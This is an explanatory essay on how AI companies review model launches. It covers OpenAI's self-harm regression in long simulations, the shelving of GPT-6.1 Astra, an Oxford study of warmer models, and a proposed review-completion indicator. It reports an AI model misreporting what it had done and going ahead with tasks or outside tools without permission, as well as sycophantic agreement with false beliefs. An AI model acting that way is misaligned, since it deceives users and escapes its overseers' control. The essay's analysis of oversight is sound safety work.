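GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well on self-harm as the June version on the standard test and the test for teenagers. A statistically significant regression appeared only in the long simulation, where the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, so a company that ran only the first two tests would have missed it.

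Unacceptable messages about emotional reliance also rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, but OpenAI did not find the increase significant. OpenAI did not discuss Luna's results in the long simulations, although Luna did nearly as badly as Sol on self-harm and was about to become the default model for free users.

OpenAI published 21 comparisons between Sol and the June version across its tests of disallowed content, images, teenage users and long conversations. Sol was significantly worse in three: self-harm in long conversations, gore and sexual content. Chance does not convincingly explain all three, because at the usual 5% threshold an equally good model would appear significantly worse in an average of about 0.5 of the 21 comparisons.

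OpenAI's online experiments showed no increase in bad responses on any of the three subjects of the simulations, and it released both models.

### Was it right to release the update?

The new Sol did worse than the June version in the self-harm simulation, but the June version was a demanding comparison. The new Sol still did better than GPT-5.3 Instant and both earlier versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the update reversed part of a recent improvement. OpenAI had also deliberately made the simulated users difficult.

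OpenAI's online evidence was better this time because it looked for bad responses. In April 2025, the GPT-4o test had measured whether people liked the answers.

The update had large benefits, too. On difficult financial, medical and legal prompts, Sol gave answers with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. Its score on HealthBench Professional, a test of the kind of help doctors need, rose from 38.4 to 54.0. People act on medical and legal answers, so keeping the old model for another month would presumably have hurt some users.

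However, these comparisons may somewhat overstate the update's gains. OpenAI measured the health gains against GPT-5.5 Instant and gave no health scores for the June update, which it used as the baseline for self-harm. Some of the improvement may already have reached users in May or June.

The lack of an increase online is also hard to interpret. OpenAI tests its models without ChatGPT's filters, which may have stopped some bad answers in the online experiments. Or the experiments may have been too small to detect an increase. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of those that go wrong rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a company would need about 7,800 conversations about self-harm with each version, or 7.8 million conversations of all kinds. OpenAI, which reports a billion weekly users, could run a test of that size, but it did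 not publish how large its experiments were or how long they lasted.

OpenAI had built the long simulations to find problems that emerge only after many messages. When the simulations showed one, OpenAI released the model and planned to explain the result later. It did not publish a limit on how large a regression it would accept or name the person who accepted this one.

The release seems defensible for most conversations but not for those about self-harm. OpenAI could have kept sending those to the June version until it understood the discrepancy, much as it sent distressed users to a different model in 2025. This would have had drawbacks, since subscribers resented the earlier router and any router will misjudge some messages. But OpenAI was already running the better model, and a mistake in a conversation about self-harm can lead to someone's death.

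### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than eight weeks later, however, OpenAI decided not to release a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it was withholding the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

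Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's new model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did poorly on "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

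OpenAI therefore let a regression block one release and not the other, even though both models were better than their predecessors in other ways. This may be partly because an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage other people's systems, and one that lies about its actions makes the damage harder to find. OpenAI had also had trouble with agents that summer. Its alignment tests for agents can block a model, but it has not described a similar blocking test for long conversations about self-harm.

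The August update also had reassuring results from real users, which may explain the different decision. Two decisions are too few to establish a policy, but OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up a finished model because of how it behaves, as it promised after the GPT-4o episode. Users kept GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

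### Warmer models make more mistakes

Many small updates are meant to make a chatbot friendlier, and a company might reasonably assume that they won't affect its factual accuracy. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested that assumption in a Nature study. They retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each one with its original version.

The training examples in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) were ordinary chatbot answers that an AI had rewritten. According to the instructions reproduced in the preprint, the AI had to express empathy, reassure users, validate their feelings and write informally, like a trusted friend. It also had to preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content" and add little to the length. An engineer who read the examples would have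 found friendlier answers with the same facts.

The researchers then asked both versions about medical topics, false information and conspiracy theories. They evaluated more than 400,000 responses, according to Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*. The warm models made more mistakes and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

The university's announcement gives the increase in mistakes as 10–30%, but the preprint gives it in percentage points, which is a much larger effect. If the original model gets 10% of questions wrong, a 30% increase raises its error rate to 13%, while an increase of 30 percentage points raises it to 40%.

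The problem was worst when users said they were sad. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so a company that checked a friendlier update with those benchmarks would have passed it. To find the problem, the company would have had to ask factual questions the way people ask them when they are upset or already believe the wrong answer.

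The researchers also trained models to sound colder and did not find the same loss of accuracy, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result. But their method was simpler than a company's post-training, which also rewards correct answers. In August, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.6 Sol and greatly reduced its factual errors at the same time. A warmer tone evidently does not have to make a model less accurate, but a company should assume it might until it has compared the two versions.

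### Testing for sycophancy in long conversations

OpenAI advertised the August version of Sol as offering "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". That is a claim about sycophancy, but the system card has no sycophancy score. OpenAI had a sycophancy test for GPT-5 a year earlier, so it may have tested Sol without publishing the results. Outsiders have no before-and-after figures to check the claim.

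The simulations in the August card are the closest thing in OpenAI's 2026 reports to a long-conversation test of sycophancy. Their main advantage is that the simulated user reacts to the model. In a fixed dialogue, the user's next message is the same whether the model has just flattered the user or told them to see a doctor. In a simulation, a flattering answer can lead the user to make a bolder claim, which the model then has to deal with.

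But these tests count violations of OpenAI's safety policies. The test for emotional reliance would presumably catch a model that encouraged someone to depend on it instead of their friends. It would probably not catch one that spent 30 messages praising a hopeless business plan, because bad business advice doesn't violate a safety policy.

A company could adapt the method to sycophancy fairly easily. Each simulated user would have a plan with a serious flaw and a reason to want approval, such as having already told their family. The user would push back whenever the model objected. Reviewers would record the message at which each version first endorsed the plan, then compare the old version with the new one. A test with a single question can miss the difference between a model that endorses the plan after two messages and one that does so after 20.

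The company would also need users with good plans, because a model can avoid sycophancy by objecting to everything. Each conversation counts as only one observation, since its messages depend on one another. Detecting an increase in bad outcomes from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 conversations per version, which makes tests with long conversations expensive. The company could reduce the cost by writing harder scenarios that the old version fails about 20% of the time. Detecting an increase to 30% would then take only about 290 conversations per version.

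### What A/B tests and ratings leave out

An A/B test with real users is more realistic than a simulation, but it can measure only what happens during the test and what the company can see. A two-week test can't show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over six months. People may also like a style at first because it is new, then tire of it.

Much of the harm from bad advice happens outside the chat. Someone who stops taking a medication after an encouraging answer may give that answer a thumbs-up and become ill a month later. Their family may notice before they do, but the company has no feedback button for families. Usage data is also hard to interpret, because a person who stops using ChatGPT may have solved their problem, switched to Claude or gone into the hospital.

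Only some users choose to rate answers, and they may differ from those who don't. Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would miss errors that users couldn't recognize. In the Oxford experiments, the warm models were wrong about medicine and conspiracy theories, and a user who already knew the right answer would have had little reason to ask.

A longer experiment can fill some of these gaps. The company could keep a small group of users on the old version for several months after everyone else has switched, then compare samples of conversations from both groups for signs of dependence, false beliefs and flattery. It would have to keep two models running and move the group to the new version early if that version turned out to be clearly safer. It would still have to ask some users how they were doing, because chat logs don't record what they did after they closed the app.

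## Calculating the share of launches reviewed

A company that classifies and tests its changes can also calculate how often it finished the required review in time. For a given quarter, the review-completion indicator is

(launches whose required review ended before the first outside user received the change) ÷ (all launches in the quarter).

The same quarter can give very different results, depending mostly on which changes the company counts as launches.

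### One quarter, three results

Suppose a company makes three flagship releases, 12 updates to deployed models, and 45 changes to prompts and routing. It finishes the required review in time for all three flagship releases, nine of the updates, and 12 of the prompt and routing changes.

| What the company counts as a launch | Launches | Reviewed in time | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases | 3 | 3 | 100% |
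| Flagship releases and model updates | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| All of these, plus prompt and routing changes | 60 | 24 | 40% |

All three percentages are correct, but if a company published only the first, many readers would assume it covered the updates too.

The combined figure of 40% can also mislead, because 45 of the 60 launches are prompt and routing changes. If the company had reviewed 36 of those changes but none of the flagship launches or updates, it would have scored 60%, even though its users would have been much less safe.

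The company should therefore report each review level separately. If the flagship releases needed a level 4 review, the updates level 3, and the prompt and routing changes level 2, the shares reviewed are 100%, 75% and 27%. It should also publish the counts, because with only three flagship releases, one missed review would lower their share to 67%.

### What counts as finishing in time

The cutoff is when someone outside the company first gets an answer from the changed service. The company should take this time from its serving logs, since an announcement may come days later or never. The review ends when the last required result is in and the person responsible has approved the release. An approval doesn't count while a required test is still running.

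| Case | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A/B test | Use the first user in the test as the cutoff |
| Opt-in preview | Treat it like an A/B test, since volunteers are still users |
| Use by staff or contracted testers | Don't count it as a launch |
| Gradual rollout | Count one launch, in the quarter when the first user received it |
| Several changes released together | Count one launch, complete only if the company reviewed the combined version at the highest level any part required |
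| Emergency fix | Count it as incomplete if any of the normal review remained, and list it separately |
| Emergency rollback to a reviewed version | Leave it out, but set a deadline for the follow-up review |
| Waiver | Count it as incomplete |
| Late review | Count it as incomplete, and report separately how many late reviews the company finished |
| Unrecorded change found later | Add it to the quarter in which it took effect, and correct that quarter's figure |

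Companies will probably like the rule for A/B tests least, because they use these tests to decide whether to release a model. But the choice of cutoff can change the result. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's Model Behavior team tried the GPT-4o update after it had won an A/B test. If OpenAI's rules required that team's check, some users had the model before the review ended, so the launch counts as incomplete under the A/B test rule. It would count as complete if the cutoff were the general release on April 24.

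The stricter cutoff gives a company a reason to finish its behavior review before anyone outside uses the model. The company can still use the A/B test results to decide whether to release the model to everyone.

Launches with waived reviews should stay in the total and count as unreviewed, even when a manager had a good reason to skip the review. If waivers counted as completed reviews, the company in the example could waive its 36 missing reviews and report 100%. Removing the waived launches from the calculation would give the same result, 24 out of 24.

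Emergency fixes should count as incomplete, because otherwise teams would have a reason to call ordinary updates emergencies. This is a little unfair, since releasing a fix early is sometimes the right decision. A company that handles emergencies well will therefore sometimes score below 100%, and it should explain why next to the figure.

A late review is still useful, because it may find a fault that the company can fix. If the company finishes ten of its 36 missing reviews in the following weeks, it will have reviewed 34 of 60 launches, or 57%. The indicator stays at 40%, because users received those ten changes before anyone had finished checking them.

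### Review dates and publication dates

Outsiders often know when a company published a safety report but not when it finished the review. OpenAI's update to GPT-5 Instant reached users on October 3, 2025, and the addendum describing its safety tests came out 24 days later. OpenAI gave no date for the tests, so the delay does not show whether the review was finished before the launch.

OpenAI wrote that it created two new sets of tests, on emotional reliance and mental health, "with this launch". This is weak evidence that OpenAI used the tests before October 3.

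OpenAI ran its new emotional-reliance and mental-health tests on the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant retrospectively, because the tests did not exist when it released that version. The August version gave acceptable answers to 50.7% of the emotional-reliance prompts and 27.3% of the mental-health prompts, compared with 97.6% and 92.6% for the October version. The tests were deliberately hard, so these scores are not success rates for ordinary conversations.

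The August launch should keep the status it had under the rules at the time, because the new test did not exist then. The company should add the new result to the old record without recalculating the indicator. Otherwise, every better test would lower the company's past scores, which would give managers a reason not to develop better tests.

The October version also did slightly worse on a few tests. Its score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The addendum lists these results but not whether anyone accepted them before the release. The company's own record should include that decision and its date, with separate dates for the end of the review and the publication of the report.

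### Weighting launches by users

Suppose a company makes two changes in a quarter. It reviews one that reaches 1 million people and fails to review another that reaches 99 million. By count, it has reviewed 50% of its launches. Weighting each launch by the number of people it reached gives

1 million ÷ (1 million + 99 million) = 1%.

The company should count the people each launch reached in a fixed period, such as its first 30 days. Otherwise a launch in the first week of the quarter would get more weight than an identical one in the last week.

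Weighting launches by number of users works best for behavior reviews, because a flattering model does more harm when more people use it. It works badly for capability reviews, since one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved organizations, so a change to that model would get very little weight, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A change that affects only teenagers would also get less weight than it deserves. The company should therefore publish the weighted figure next to the unweighted one.

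A company could also measure the share of its traffic answered by a fully reviewed version of the service. Suppose an unreviewed prompt edit goes live during a 90-day quarter, and the company finishes reviewing the edited version 18 days later. If traffic is steady, reviewed versions answered 80% of the quarter's traffic. Splitting the edit into ten smaller ones released on the same day would not change this figure. The measure also gives the company a reason to finish late reviews quickly.

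However, a single unreviewed edit makes all later traffic count as unreviewed until the company reviews the current version. A company with 33 unreviewed prompt and routing changes might score close to zero every quarter, so its managers could not tell whether things were improving.

### What completion leaves out

A review can count as complete even if it was done poorly. For example, the review of the GPT-4o update could have counted as complete, although OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days.

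*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "key risk indicators", which are measurable signs of how large a risk is, from "key control indicators", which are signs of how well the protections work. A model's score on a hacking test is an example of the first, and the number of successful jailbreaks per month is an example of the second. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the same terms to the companies' own safety policies.

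Review completion is closer to a control indicator, because a review is a protection. But it is a weak indicator, since it measures only whether the company did the review.

Campos and colleagues also link the two kinds of indicator to an acceptable level of risk. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. No comparable estimate exists for review completion, so nobody can say how much a company's risk rises when its score falls from 90% to 80%.

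A company can make the indicator more useful by publishing other measures with it.

| Measure | What to count | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden objections | Launches that went ahead although a reviewer had objected | Yes, if OpenAI had recorded the testers' doubts as an objection |
| Failed tests accepted | Launches that missed a limit the company had set in advance | None reported; OpenAI had no sycophancy test |
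| Unrecorded changes | Changes that appear in the serving logs but not in the change record | None known |
| Later reclassifications | Changes that a second reader moved to a higher review level | None known |
| Rollbacks | Launches that the company reversed or had to fix urgently | Yes |

Overridden objections are easy to count only when they are formal. For example, if OpenAI's leaders reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, that should leave a record. The GPT-4o testers, however, had only an impression. A company should let such testers register an objection without having to prove it, and count the objection even if the launch turns out well.

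The company must decide which results are failures before it can count the failures it accepted. A company that sets no limits for its tests will never have to report accepting a failed one. OpenAI published no limit for the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't tell whether its result in the self-harm simulation counted as a failure.

Later reclassifications can show that the denominator was too small. Suppose the company in the example also classified 200 changes as needing only a record. Someone outside the product team rereads 50 of them at random and finds that three should have had at least the short test set. This suggests that about 12 of the 200 were launches, which lowers the indicator from 40% to 33% (24 of 72). Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be as low as three or as high as 33, which would put the indicator at 38% or 26%, respectively.

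Outside reviewers may also disagree with a company's classification. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a company later accepts such a finding, it should record a reclassification.

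AI companies can track rollbacks with a measure that software teams often use, the "change failure rate", which is the share of releases that soon need a rollback or an urgent fix. Google's DORA research program helped make it a standard measure. If the company in the example had to reverse or urgently fix three of its 60 launches, its rate would be 5%.

The rate is harder to interpret for AI models than for ordinary software, because a crash is obvious but a model can flatter people for months before anyone decides that it has failed. The rate may therefore be low because the company is bad at noticing faults, or high because it is willing to admit mistakes. Comparing reviewed launches with unreviewed ones can also mislead, since the riskiest changes should get the most review and may fail more often even if the reviews work well.

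The company should also count the releases that its reviews stopped. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, would not appear in the review-completion indicator because users never received it.

### Raising the score without reviewing more

Once managers have to report an indicator, some will look for the easiest way to improve it. The company in the example could raise its score in several ways without doing any more reviews.

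| What the company does | Calculation | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| Enters one reviewed update as ten separate launches | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Releases its 33 unreviewed prompt and routing changes in three batches | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Relabels those 33 changes as needing only a record | 24 of 27 | 89% |
| Counts only flagship releases | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The first trick is fairly easy to prevent by counting a release as one launch, however many parts it has. But that rule makes batching possible, and batching makes faults harder to trace. The company should therefore publish the number of changes next to the number of launches. If launches fell from 60 to 30 between two consecutive quarters while changes stayed at 60, a reader would know to ask why.

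Relabeling is harder to spot from outside, because some changes do need only a record. Rereading a random sample blind is probably the best protection. The company should also set its definitions at the start of the year. If it has to revise them, it should calculate the indicator under both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters, so readers can tell whether the process improved or only the labels changed.

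The company can also raise the share of launches reviewed by making the required review easier. If one slow test causes most of the missed deadlines, dropping that test will raise the share immediately. Removing it may be sensible if the test is useless, but the company should record the removal as a weakened safeguard.

Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have incentives to pass on good news, so senior leaders may see only a small part of the risk information. They recommend that the executive in charge of risk management should not also make the decisions that create the risk. They also want auditors who report to the board, because without independent checks a risk process can become "purely performative".

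The people who release models should not calculate the review-completion indicator. Their bonuses should not depend on it either, since relabeling 33 prompt changes is much less work than reviewing them.

### Example rules for escalation

Campos and colleagues recommend "if-then" rules, in which reaching a threshold requires a specific response. If a company cannot achieve the protection a risk requires, they want it to stop development until it can. The illustrative rules below apply the same idea to missed reviews. A company would have to adjust the numbers to how often it releases changes.

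| If this happens | The company does this |
|---|---|
| Any level 4 launch goes out before its review ends | Withdraws or restricts the change and tells the board's safety committee within a day |
| Two or more level 3 launches in a quarter miss their reviews | Requires a senior executive outside the product team to approve each further level 3 launch |
| The company reviews fewer than 80% of level 2 launches in time | Pauses changes at that level, except urgent fixes, until it has cleared the backlog |
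| More than 5% of a sample of record-only changes belong at a higher level | Doubles the next sample and has someone outside the product team classify new changes |
| Engineers find an unrecorded change | Investigates within a week and corrects the quarter's figure |
| A manager overrides a reviewer's objection | Sends the objection and the manager's written reasons to the safety committee before release |

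The first two rules use counts because percentages vary widely when there are few launches. In the example quarter, the company missed three level 3 reviews and finished only 27% of its level 2 reviews, so both responses would apply. It would probably have to slow down for some weeks. If that seems too slow, the company can hire more testers or require less review for some changes, but it would have to make that choice openly.

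### What public documents can verify

An outsider can match release notes to safety reports by date and model, then calculate the share of announced updates that have a published report. This share is a useful measure of openness, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the review-completion indicator, because some reviews never lead to a report and some reports describe tests that the company ran too late.

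For example, of the eight latest titles on OpenAI's deployment safety page, only that of the addendum for the October 29, 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna includes an exact date. None includes the date when testing ended. The table compares what an outsider can find in public documents with what an assessor could check with full access to the company's records.

| Question | Public documents | Full access to records |
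|---|---|---|
| How many launches were there? | Only the announced ones | The change record, compared with the serving logs |
| When did the first outside user receive a change? | Usually the announced date, which may come after an A/B test | The serving logs |
| When did the review end? | Rarely disclosed | Dated test results and approvals |
| Did anyone object? | Only if the company or an employee reveals it | Interviews and internal messages |
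| Were the tests good enough? | Partly, from published methods and scores | The prompts, answers and grading instructions |

Public documents are most useful for finding contradictions. If a company claimed to have reviewed every update before release, but its own report described a required test that it ran a week after release, a reader could show that the claim was false. Without such a contradiction, the reader has to trust the company or someone who has seen its records.

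### What embedded assessors could check

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies in late 2026. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo noted that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. An assessor who receives only the finished model can't learn whether the company reviewed it in time.

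Anthropic's program gives broader access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

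Those redactions can be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been removed.

This problem should be smaller for a review-completion figure. METR could confirm, for example, that Anthropic had reviewed 24 of 60 launches in time without describing any of them, and the number probably wouldn't help a competitor. The reasons for an overridden objection might be more sensitive, but METR could still publish the number of overridden objections.

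OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, but each has its own assignment:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.
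- METR will first look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on OpenAI's alignment evaluations for post-training.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments is an audit of which launches OpenAI reviewed. Transluce may come closest to answering a related question, whether the reviews are any good, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce staff will see selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses to share.

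Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This restriction has little effect on the review-completion indicator, because internal models are not launches. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on unpublished details.

Critics object that OpenAI promised much more. Altman said in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects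 to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on talking to staff would affect the count of overridden objections most. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. An assessor with the access Von Arx describes could have checked every formal test of the GPT-4o update without learning about the Slack channel on sycophancy that The New York Times reported.

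Even if an employee mentioned such an objection, Apollo Research might not be able to publish it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence before publishing information from a conversation with staff. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Assessors could still check the indicator if a company agreed to share the necessary records. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A suitable claim would be "We finished the required review before release for 24 of our 60 launches this quarter." With only 24 reviews, an assessor could check the dates and approvals of every one.

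Checking the 60 is harder, because an assessor who works from the company's list will not find a launch that the company left off it. The assessor needs the serving logs, preferably all of them. If the company shares logs for only a random sample of 100 hours from a 90-day quarter, the assessor would have an almost 50% chance of missing an unrecorded change that was live for 16 hours, which is how long Grok's antisemitic posts lasted.

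The assessor should repeat the check every quarter, whether or not the company has just released a flagship model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent, since it examined whole companies and was designed to be repeated periodically rather than timed to public releases. But the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it. A company with a poor completion rate would have an obvious reason to refuse, so the company being assessed should agree to publication before anyone calculates the figure.

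OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is a poor reason to delay publishing a completion rate, because a company can't undo a missed deadline by finishing the review later.
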